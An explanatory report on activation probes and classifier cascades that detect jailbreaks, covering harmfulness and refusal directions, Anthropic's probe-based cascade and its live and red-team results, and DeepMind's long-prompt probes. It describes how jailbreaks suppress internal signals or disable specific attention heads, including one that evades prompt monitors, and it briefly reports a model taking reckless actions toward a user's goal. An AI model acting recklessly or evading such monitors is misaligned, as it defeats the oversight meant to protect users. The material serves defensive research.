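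A monitor could use the separation by scoring every request on both directions and raising a flag when either score exceeds a threshold, say 1.5.

| Request | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Flag on harmfulness? | Flag on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Plain harmful | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbroken | 2.6 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

The harmfulness and refusal readings agree on plain requests, so a test without jailbreaks could not show which is better. The jailbreak cuts the refusal score from 3 to 0.4, and the model answers. But the harmfulness score falls only to 2.6, so a monitor that reads harmfulness still catches the jailbreak. Reading harmfulness should also cause fewer false alarms when a model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, since such a request would score high only on refusal.

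Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some real jailbreaks, where the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal. It caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated text filter. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests, which could be useful to companies that let customers retrain their models.

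Independent evidence suggests that such readings measure more than an approaching refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which draft all the tokens of an answer together and refine them in rounds. A classifier read the activations at the answer's positions before the model had filled in any words. Harmful requests that the model then answered had a median score of 0.998, while harmless requests that it then refused had a median of 0.008. A classifier that detected only refusals would have produced the opposite result. However, one in ten of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so refusal probably influenced the reading in some cases.

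### Does the harm signal survive every jailbreak?

The evidence that jailbreaks work by reducing the harm signal is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But a lower score can still be above the threshold, as in the invented example, and the jailbreaks that lowered the score most were not the most successful ones. Jailbreaks therefore probably also work in other ways.

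Chua and colleagues measured both directions before the model began to answer, using three well-known jailbreaks that had succeeded, and each showed a different pattern. The first left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal, like the jailbreak in the table. The second suppressed harmfulness and left refusal active, but the model still answered, so a strong signal along the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. The third suppressed both, which made its prompts look much like harmless ones, so a monitor that read only the prompt would miss it along either direction.

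The researchers then re-estimated both directions from the first 32 tokens of answers and measured the jailbroken answers against them, taking each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaked. Answers from the two jailbreaks that had suppressed only one signal now looked like ordinary harmful content along both directions. Answers from the jailbreak that had suppressed both were distinguishable from harmless ones, but their signals were weaker. Monitoring the answer as well as the prompt therefore helps, as it does for text filters, though it helps least against the jailbreak that suppressed both signals. Chua and colleagues found the same arrangement of directions in five model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

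In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (June 2026), Yin, Han and Li looked for the parts of the model that maintain the signal. Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel, each moving different information between tokens. The researchers took the refusal direction from a middle layer and calculated how much each earlier head contributed to it. They compared these contributions for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. They obtained only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B from about 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, because most attempts failed.

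In Llama-3-8B, 118 of the 416 attention heads examined responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Under the jailbreaks, 80 of these changed little, 21 became weaker and 17 became stronger. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mainly in the middle layers. Llama-2-7B had a similar division. Interfering with eight of the weakened heads in Llama-3-8B made it answer 95% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, compared with only 4% when the researchers interfered with 21 random heads. So a jailbreak can succeed by disabling a small part of the model while many other heads continue to respond to harm. Suppressing the strengthened heads during jailbreaks cut activity in the middle layers by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B, so these heads are one source of the remaining signal, though probably not the only one.

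This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' findings, because the signal that survived in the middle layers lay along the refusal direction, which jailbreaks are supposed to suppress. The choice of layer probably explains the conflict. Yin and colleagues took their direction from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Chua and colleagues found that in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate only in late layers. A "refusal" direction taken from layer 12 may therefore largely measure harmfulness.

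Yin and colleagues also built a detector from the parts of the model whose activity best separates harmful from harmless requests. It needs no training beyond choosing these parts and a threshold. They tested it on ten datasets, each split evenly between harmful and harmless inputs, and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector catches most harmful inputs and raises few false alarms. They averaged F1 over the two classes, so guessing would score about 0.5. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals and with WildGuard, a dedicated text filter. ToxicChat is a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

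| What makes the judgement | Refusals alone, all datasets | Detector or filter, all datasets | Detector or filter, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.645 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.666 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.788 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (text filter) | – | 0.880 | 0.707 |

In every model, the activations contained more information about harm than the refusals did. But only the detector for Llama-3-8B matched WildGuard overall, and the one for Gemma-27B did worse than guessing on ToxicChat. ToxicChat contains real conversations, which are closer to what a live service receives, so the poor scores on it deserve more weight than they get in an average over ten datasets.

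### Which layers to read

If harmfulness has to share the activations with everything else the model is working out, the choice of layer could decide whether a detector works. Several studies from 2026 find the clearest signals after the early layers and before the last one. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, turned the activations at eight layers into predictions of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

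H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the predicted probability of token t and the sum runs over all possible tokens. H is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They then looked at whether H tended to rise or fall over the course of the prompt.

Average uncertainty (entropy) separated harmful from harmless prompts well in only one of three models, but the trend in uncertainty worked more consistently. The signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the way through the layers. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. When the trend was measured by rank correlation, AUROC fell from 0.798 at a layer about 69% of the way through to 0.718 at the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.796 to 0.458 in Gemma-7B. It hardly changed in Qwen3-8B. A simpler measure, the share of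 steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.941 in the Llama and Qwen models at the 69% depth.

When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, AUROC for the simpler measure fell to about 0.35 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.44 in Gemma, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that entropy reflects how a prompt is built and not whether it is harmful. They did not check whether their harmful prompts obtained harmful answers, so the study supports reading intermediate layers more than it supports using entropy to detect jailbreaks.

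Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed prompts through all the layers of a model in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They collected 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, they sorted these by distance from a new prompt and recorded the average rank of the ten closest harmless ones. An ordinary harmless prompt has harmless neighbours throughout, so this average stays low. The jailbreaks were closer to harmful prompts in the middle layers and drifted towards harmless ones later, sometimes moving back and forth. A detector trained only on the trajectories of harmless prompts can flag this movement as unusual, so it does not need examples of jailbreaks.

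On Llama-2-7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks but also flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, which would be far too many for a live service. It flagged 2% of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, partly because a quarter of its harmless references were look-alikes. Against attackers who knew how it worked, it caught 76% of attempts on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while none of four earlier detectors that also read internal signals caught more than 28%. Using many layers probably makes the detector harder to evade, since an attacker has to make the whole path through them look harmless.

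HERALD, a method from Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), also follows harmfulness across layers, but with much less computation. It estimates a harmfulness direction at each layer, projects the prompt's activations onto it, and summarises the resulting curve in seven numbers, including its slope and the layer where harmfulness first appears. A network with 288 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the paper on HERALD, reports an F1 of 98.4 out of 100 for detecting jailbreaks, compared with 96.9 for the best text filter it tested.

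No single layer is best for every purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness and refusal separate most clearly around layer 27 of 32, though other signals peak earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that the most informative layer differs between models and even between prompts. But Chua and colleagues found that their directions separated best at about the same relative depth in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

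### Whether a model needs the signal

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and jailbreaks that were already public. Some findings also hold at around 70 billion parameters, but Chua and colleagues did not test closed commercial models. No single direction covers every subject. The harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found varied across risk categories, while the refusal directions were more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. A developer who wants to block help with biological weapons would probably need examples from biology, since a direction based on theft and fraud might measure something else.

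A detector can work well with a signal that merely accompanies harm, as long as attackers do not try to remove it. An attacker who does try can look for a prompt that hides the signal and still gets the harmful answer. This would not work if the model needed the signal to write the answer, because removing the signal would also ruin the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that the harmfulness direction influences how a model assesses a request and whether it refuses, but not that the model needs this direction to answer. A model can use its knowledge of chemistry to explain a reaction whether or not it represents the explanation as dangerous. The knowledge itself may be harder to hide, but models also use it in harmless chemistry lessons, so a monitor that flagged it would raise many false alarms.

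The jailbreak that suppressed both signals is the clearest evidence that a model can write harmful answers without a strong signal along these directions. The model's activations looked nearly harmless along both directions before it began answering, and showed only a moderate signal as it wrote. This counts against the strong reading of Amodei's promise for any monitor that relies on these directions alone. Chua and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse whenever either signal appeared. The training cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9%, but the rate for this one fell only from 35% to 29%, because there was little signal for the training to strengthen.

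## Detecting jailbreaks with a probe in a live service

Some jailbreaks leave little trace in the activations, so a probe can't guarantee that it will catch every attack, but it is still useful if it catches enough of them without using too much compute. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, uses a probe to check every exchange while Claude writes. A text classifier, which takes more compute, reads only the exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The probe learns its weights from labelled conversations, whereas most of the harmfulness directions in the previous section came from subtracting one average from another.

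### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, even though the protected model has already done so. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested detectors that reuse the protected model's computation. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to get information about making biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers. The detectors read only the prompt, not the answer.

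The researchers tried three ways of turning the activations for a long prompt into one verdict. The first probe averaged the activations over all the tokens and scored the average. It did worse than the smallest text classifier in the comparison, because the dangerous part of a long prompt may be only a few words, which have little effect on the average. The second probe scored each token separately, kept a running average of the scores and used its highest value. For the third, the researchers added a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and read the activations at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token, but processing it increased computation by about 3%.

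The second and third probes performed about equally well. They beat a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model, but not one that used 9%. The second probe needed almost no extra compute. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained to recognise harm, worked about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much compute as the model.

They then used the cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and a share f of harmless prompts goes on to the second, the total cost per prompt is about

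C = C₁ + f · C₂.

If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as running the model, the second uses 100%, and 5% of prompts reach the second stage, then the cascade uses 5.1%, about a twentieth of what the second stage would use alone. In the tests, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without making detection significantly worse. Some cascades did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, probably because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

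The people who wrote the test attacks were not trying to fool a probe. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. They also warned that an attacker who gets a prompt past the cascade's weak first stage never faces the strong second one.

### How the probe scores an exchange

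The probe in the 2026 system computes a score for each token t,

z_t = w · a_t + b,

which is the weighted sum from the earlier probe formula before the function σ turns it into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 3 to about 95% and a score of −3 to about 5%.

The list a_t contains the activations from every layer, joined end to end. The researchers therefore did not have to pick the layer that best shows harmfulness, which differs from model to model, because training gives larger weights to the more useful layers.

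Scores for single tokens are noisy. A word such as "toxin" might produce a high score in a harmless biology lesson, and if one high score were enough to stop the answer, the service would interrupt many harmless conversations. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

Harmful content usually continues for more than a few words, so it raises the average, while an isolated spike has little effect on it. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in the tests, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

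In a live service, the probe uses a running average instead:

m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1},

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest score counts. The service then has to remember only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the running average, but they used it when they tested the probe, so the test results include any loss from the mismatch.

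The table shows both averages for two invented sequences of five tokens. The window covers three tokens instead of 16, α is 0.25, the running average starts at the first score, and the probe raises a flag when an average rises above 0.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike: score | −4 | −3 | 5 | −4 | −3 |
| Three-token average | – | – | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
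| Running average | −4 | −3.8 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| Sustained run: score | −4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-token average | – | – | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Running average | −4 | −2.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The spike reaches a score of 5, which on its own would mean a probability of over 99%, but neither average rises above 0. The sustained run peaks at the same score and triggers both. The window average flags it at the third token and the simpler running average at the fourth, a delay of one token in this example.

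### Why training spares harmless openings

The training data have one label per exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one turns to a weapon and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. If training gave every token its exchange's label, the identical openings would be labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. The probe could then do no better than give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

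Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. For each exchange the loss is

L = Σ c_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with c_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ),

where both sums run over the tokens from the point where the window is full. For a predicted probability p, the penalty ℓ is −log p if the exchange is harmful (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless (y = 0). The constant τ controls how strongly the weights c_t favour high scores. If it is very large, all tokens count equally, and if it is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token matters. The researchers set it to 1.

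Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, because the first two positions belong to a harmless opening. With equal weights, the loss would be about 4 at each of the first two positions and about 2.7 on average, so training would push up the scores for the opening. With the new weights, the third position counts for 99.8% of the total and the loss falls to about 0.06. The probe can therefore give the opening low scores without incurring a large loss.

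Now suppose a harmless exchange has the same three scores, so the 3 is a mistake. The loss would be about 1.0 with equal weights, which average the mistake with the two correct scores, but it is about 3.0 with the new weights. This larger penalty for a single mistaken high score suits a live service, where one flag can stop the rest of the answer no matter how many earlier tokens the probe scored correctly.

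Anthropic's 2025 output classifier learned to flag answers before the dangerous detail appeared. The new loss provides less of that early warning but causes fewer false alarms. The averaging and the weighting each reduced successful attacks on their own, and combining them worked best. The combination also beat a method that used the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange.

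A text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each exchange with a probability of being harmful. Yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. The researchers used only about a quarter of their data because more examples did not improve the probe. This suggests that the probe's simple form, not a shortage of examples, limits its performance.

### What a probe costs to run

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. With L layers and d activations per layer, that makes 2Ld operations per token. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which gives about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many. Even if both figures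 for Gemma were twice as large, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, less than a five-thousandth of the classifier's.

Training the probe also takes few resources. The researchers found that moving stored activations in and out of memory took much longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed the activations during training and tried several versions of the probe on them at once.

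Building a probe into a live service is harder than the arithmetic alone would suggest. The service processes tokens from many users together, and the mixture changes at every step, so the software has to track which activations belong to which request. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A probe can run inline, where it can stop an answer, or in the background, where it adds no delay but can only report what it detects.

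Even an inline probe cannot stop an answer instantly in vLLM, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. At least one more token comes out after the probe flags the answer, and more may follow under heavy load. If the service waits for a slow probe, every request in the same batch also waits. The operator must also decide what happens when a probe fails to respond in time. Letting the answer continue leaves text unchecked, but stopping it means a software fault can cause a refusal. Khatri recommends stopping where unchecked text would be worse than a truncated answer, a condition that help with biological weapons largely meets.

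### Tests on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues first tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all attempts to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the red-teamers behind these exchanges had contributed attempts to the training data. To compare detectors fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

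When the probe used activations from all the layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers always gave worse results. The probe is only a single weighted sum, yet it outperformed a small text classifier and almost matched one three times that size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. Students and researchers in biology and chemistry are most likely to notice this difference, and their questions make up only part of a general collection such as WildChat.

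The 1.4% may be too low. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it, even if the model had already produced some harmful text. They also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test shows little about very long ones. And the attacks were recordings, so attackers couldn't adapt them after seeing what the probe caught.

The probe and the text classifiers made different errors. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by how harmful each detector rated them, then measured how well the rankings agreed. The probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other. Because of this difference, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more attacks than the two text classifiers did together, and used less compute than they did.

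A likely reason is that the text classifier has to interpret a disguised request itself, while the probe reads the protected model's internals after that model has interpreted the request. This would fit the theoretical argument that a monitor inside the model can detect things a weaker outside filter cannot work out in the time available. The experiment does not show that this caused the improvement, because the probe and the classifiers also differ in form and training.

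For each pair, the researchers combined the two scores as

z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂,

and chose the α that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself. This makes the reported result look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small here, since there was only one number to choose and equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. In the same tests, a cascade of the two was more robust than the Haiku classifier and cost about a hundredth as much as running that classifier on everything.

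### A month on live traffic

In the production system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a fairly low threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

With a final threshold of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.7, so the answer would continue. If the classifier score were 1 instead, the result would be 1.55 and the system would refuse. The text classifier can clear an exchange that the probe flagged, but the probe's score still counts in the final decision.

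Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system usually judges real traffic without its decisions taking effect. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

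The table compares this system with the three earlier designs. Costs are relative to the first design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in enough detail.

| System | Model it protected | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
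| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier and about an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

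Most of the second saving came from replacing the small language model in the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The rest came from sending fewer exchanges to the text classifier in the second stage. In the cascade without a probe, the small language model checked every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the cost. The other 23%, or 6.4 units in the table, paid for the second stage, which read about 10% of the traffic. With the probe, the second stage reads 5.5% of the traffic, which reduces the 6.4 units to about 3.5, the cost in the table.

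The probe did not reduce refusals, however. The new system refused 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic compares with 0.38% for its original 2025 filters, a drop of 87%. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the new system. These figures come from different models and periods, and each depends on the threshold the researchers set. The safest conclusion is that the probe greatly reduced the computation the defence needed while keeping refusals low.

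### Did the probe make the system more robust?

Red-teamers tested the new system for an estimated 1,736 hours, using about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak, because no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the vulnerability worked on six or seven questions, which meets their looser definition of a universal jailbreak.

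One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four systems. But a count of one is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution,

P(N = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!,

where μ is the average number we would expect from that many queries. A 95% interval for μ contains the values that fit a count of one reasonably well. At the lower end, the chance of finding one or more is only 2.5%, which gives μ = 0.025. At the upper end, the chance of finding one or none is only 2.5%, which gives μ = 5.57. Dividing by 198 turns these into rates of 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries.

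This interval contains the rates of all three earlier systems, including the separate classifiers' 0.019. A direct comparison is similarly inconclusive. If the new system were only as strong as the separate classifiers, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. For the cascade without a probe, the figure is about 50%. To bring that figure below 5%, red-teamers would have had to send about 470,000 queries without finding a high-risk vulnerability.

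Real attempts are not independent, since a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The improvement in robustness is therefore plausible but not established. Greatly reducing the cost with no sign of weaker protection is still valuable, especially for a developer who would otherwise choose between an expensive filter and none.

Other differences complicate the comparison. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the models behind the earlier filters, and if it declines more harmful requests itself, red-teamers would find fewer vulnerabilities regardless of what the probe contributed. When comparing the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues argued that differences between the protected models matter little, because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends mostly on its classifier. Changes to the rules should instead have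 helped red-teamers find more vulnerabilities in the last two systems, because they could see example questions and the criteria for grading answers, and the top reward rose to $35,000.

The preceding cascade gives a stronger reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on it that worked on all eight questions either, yet expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks. This does not show that the new system has the same weakness, because the preceding cascade had no probe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its tests of the model's own behaviour, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

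It is also unclear how well the probe resists attack. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters, because an attacker who can control what Claude writes will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal representations. This may be right, but the red-teamers attacked the probe and the text classifier together, so their results don't show how well the probe would hold up alone. Researchers have also found a jailbreak of open models that made harmful prompts look nearly harmless along the directions they measured. A probe that combines all the layers might still detect it, though nobody has shown this for Claude.

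The low threshold of the first stage gives some protection, because an attacker can avoid the text classifier only by keeping the probe's score among the least suspicious 94.5% of traffic for the entire exchange. This is harder than keeping it just below the level for a refusal. But an attacker who succeeds then faces only the model's own refusal training and any monitoring the developer does afterwards.

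### Why most flags are false alarms

Anthropic has not published how much of its traffic is harmful, so we have to assume a number to estimate how many flags are correct. Suppose the service handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A system that flags 0.05% of exchanges raises 5,000 flags. Even if it catches all 100 attempts, the other 4,900 flags are false alarms, so at least 98% of flagged exchanges are harmless. If it catches only half the attempts, 99% of flagged exchanges are harmless.

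Most flags were also wrong in the earlier invented example, where the detector had a false positive rate of 1%. The new system flags a far smaller share of harmless exchanges, but an even larger share of its flags are wrong because harmful requests are a hundred times rarer here. Even if the system caught all 100 harmful attempts, it could raise only 200 flags, rather than the current 5,000, for half of them to be correct. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful instead of the assumed 100, up to a fifth of the current flags could be correct.

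These proportions affect what a developer can reasonably do with a flag. Refusing one exchange in 2,000 is a small burden for most users. Suspending an account after a single flag would be unfair, because in the example at least 49 of every 50 suspensions would fall on innocent users. Staff would also struggle to review the flags by hand, since 5,000 flags at five minutes each would take over 400 hours. Developers therefore need further evidence, such as repeated flags on the same account, before they act against a user.

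A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing Fable 5's sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Many more false alarms are easier to accept when the user still gets some help. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. A session can contain many exchanges, so this rate can't be compared directly with 0.05% of exchanges.

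### What developers disclose about newer models

The month of live results comes from Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's newer models have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Fable 5 has the company's standard classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, plus new ones that respond to whole topics. The new ones cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. The card's introduction calls them classifiers, a term that covers both text filters and probes.

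Anthropic does report monitoring Mythos 5's activations automatically, but to assess the model's own behavior. It looks for signs that the model is aware it is misbehaving or being tested but has not written so. From such analyses, the company concluded that when the model took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, it represented those actions internally as transgressive. The method is closely related to a jailbreak probe, but it is meant to detect misconduct by the model rather than misuse by the user.

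Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists analyses of the model's internals under the alignment assessment. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, and its updated cybersecurity safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again with cybersecurity and biology safeguards for general users.

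It is unclear from these descriptions how much of the blocking a probe does, so the 1% increase in computation and the 0.05% refusal rate may not apply to the Fable models. Their safeguards also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately blocks more borderline requests. OpenAI has been more specific about the type of monitor it uses, at least for GPT-5.6, whose cyber defences include classifiers that work on activations. Google DeepMind has also developed probes for Gemini, and its experiments are most informative about how probes perform when the inputs differ from the training data.

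## How well probes hold up on unfamiliar inputs

A probe is trained on examples its developer has collected, but the prompts it later has to classify may be much longer, cover other subjects or hide their purpose in new ways. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Google DeepMind has tested its own probes on several kinds of shift, and other researchers have examined what probes learn to recognise.

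### DeepMind's tests on cyber misuse

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions, so a detector can easily flag harmless requests. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt.

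The training set was small and almost entirely short prompts, with 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turned into an attack over several messages. No test prompt appeared in training, and the test sets also contained different kinds of prompts. For example, the ordinary traffic in training came from one Google product, while the ordinary test prompts were coding requests from another.

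The researchers used four harmless test sets and five sets of attacks. One harmless set contained security questions, such as how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Another contained prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The long attacks were similar, but with a harmful request somewhere in or around the code. The researchers also tested public jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded.

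To compare detectors by a single number, they calculated a weighted error,

E = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks. This reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise the same kind of error on separate data.

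### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains a 100-token request for an attack. Each of those tokens scores 10, every other token scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. If the prompt is 200 tokens long, the average is 4, so the probe flags it. If the prompt is a million tokens long, the average is −1.9988, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the request, so the probe doesn't flag it.

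An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It computes

f = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the list of activations for token j after a small neural network has processed it. The learned list v determines the token's score and the learned list q determines its weight. The probes usually have several such pairs of lists, called heads, and add up their results.

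If q · yⱼ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens in the example, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. This is enough in the short prompt, where the harmful tokens receive 99% of the total weight and the result is about 9.9. In the long prompt, they receive only 1.5% because there are so many other tokens, and the result is −1.8. Training on short prompts does not push a probe to learn the much larger weights that long prompts require.

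Taking the highest score in the prompt solves this problem because extra harmless tokens can't lower the maximum, but they can raise it by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a 200-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a million-token prompt would cause one 63% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the two ideas. For each window of ten tokens, it computes an attention-weighted average,

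s_t = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where both sums run over the ten tokens ending at token t, αⱼ is a token's weight and vⱼ is its score. The output is the highest s_t anywhere in the prompt. Tokens outside a window don't affect its average, so a long prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. As in Anthropic's probe, the window also reduces the effect of an isolated high score, unless the probe gives that token most of the weight.

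| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, then used with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

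The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on some. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the training machines' memory. The rolling probe did almost as well without any long training prompts.

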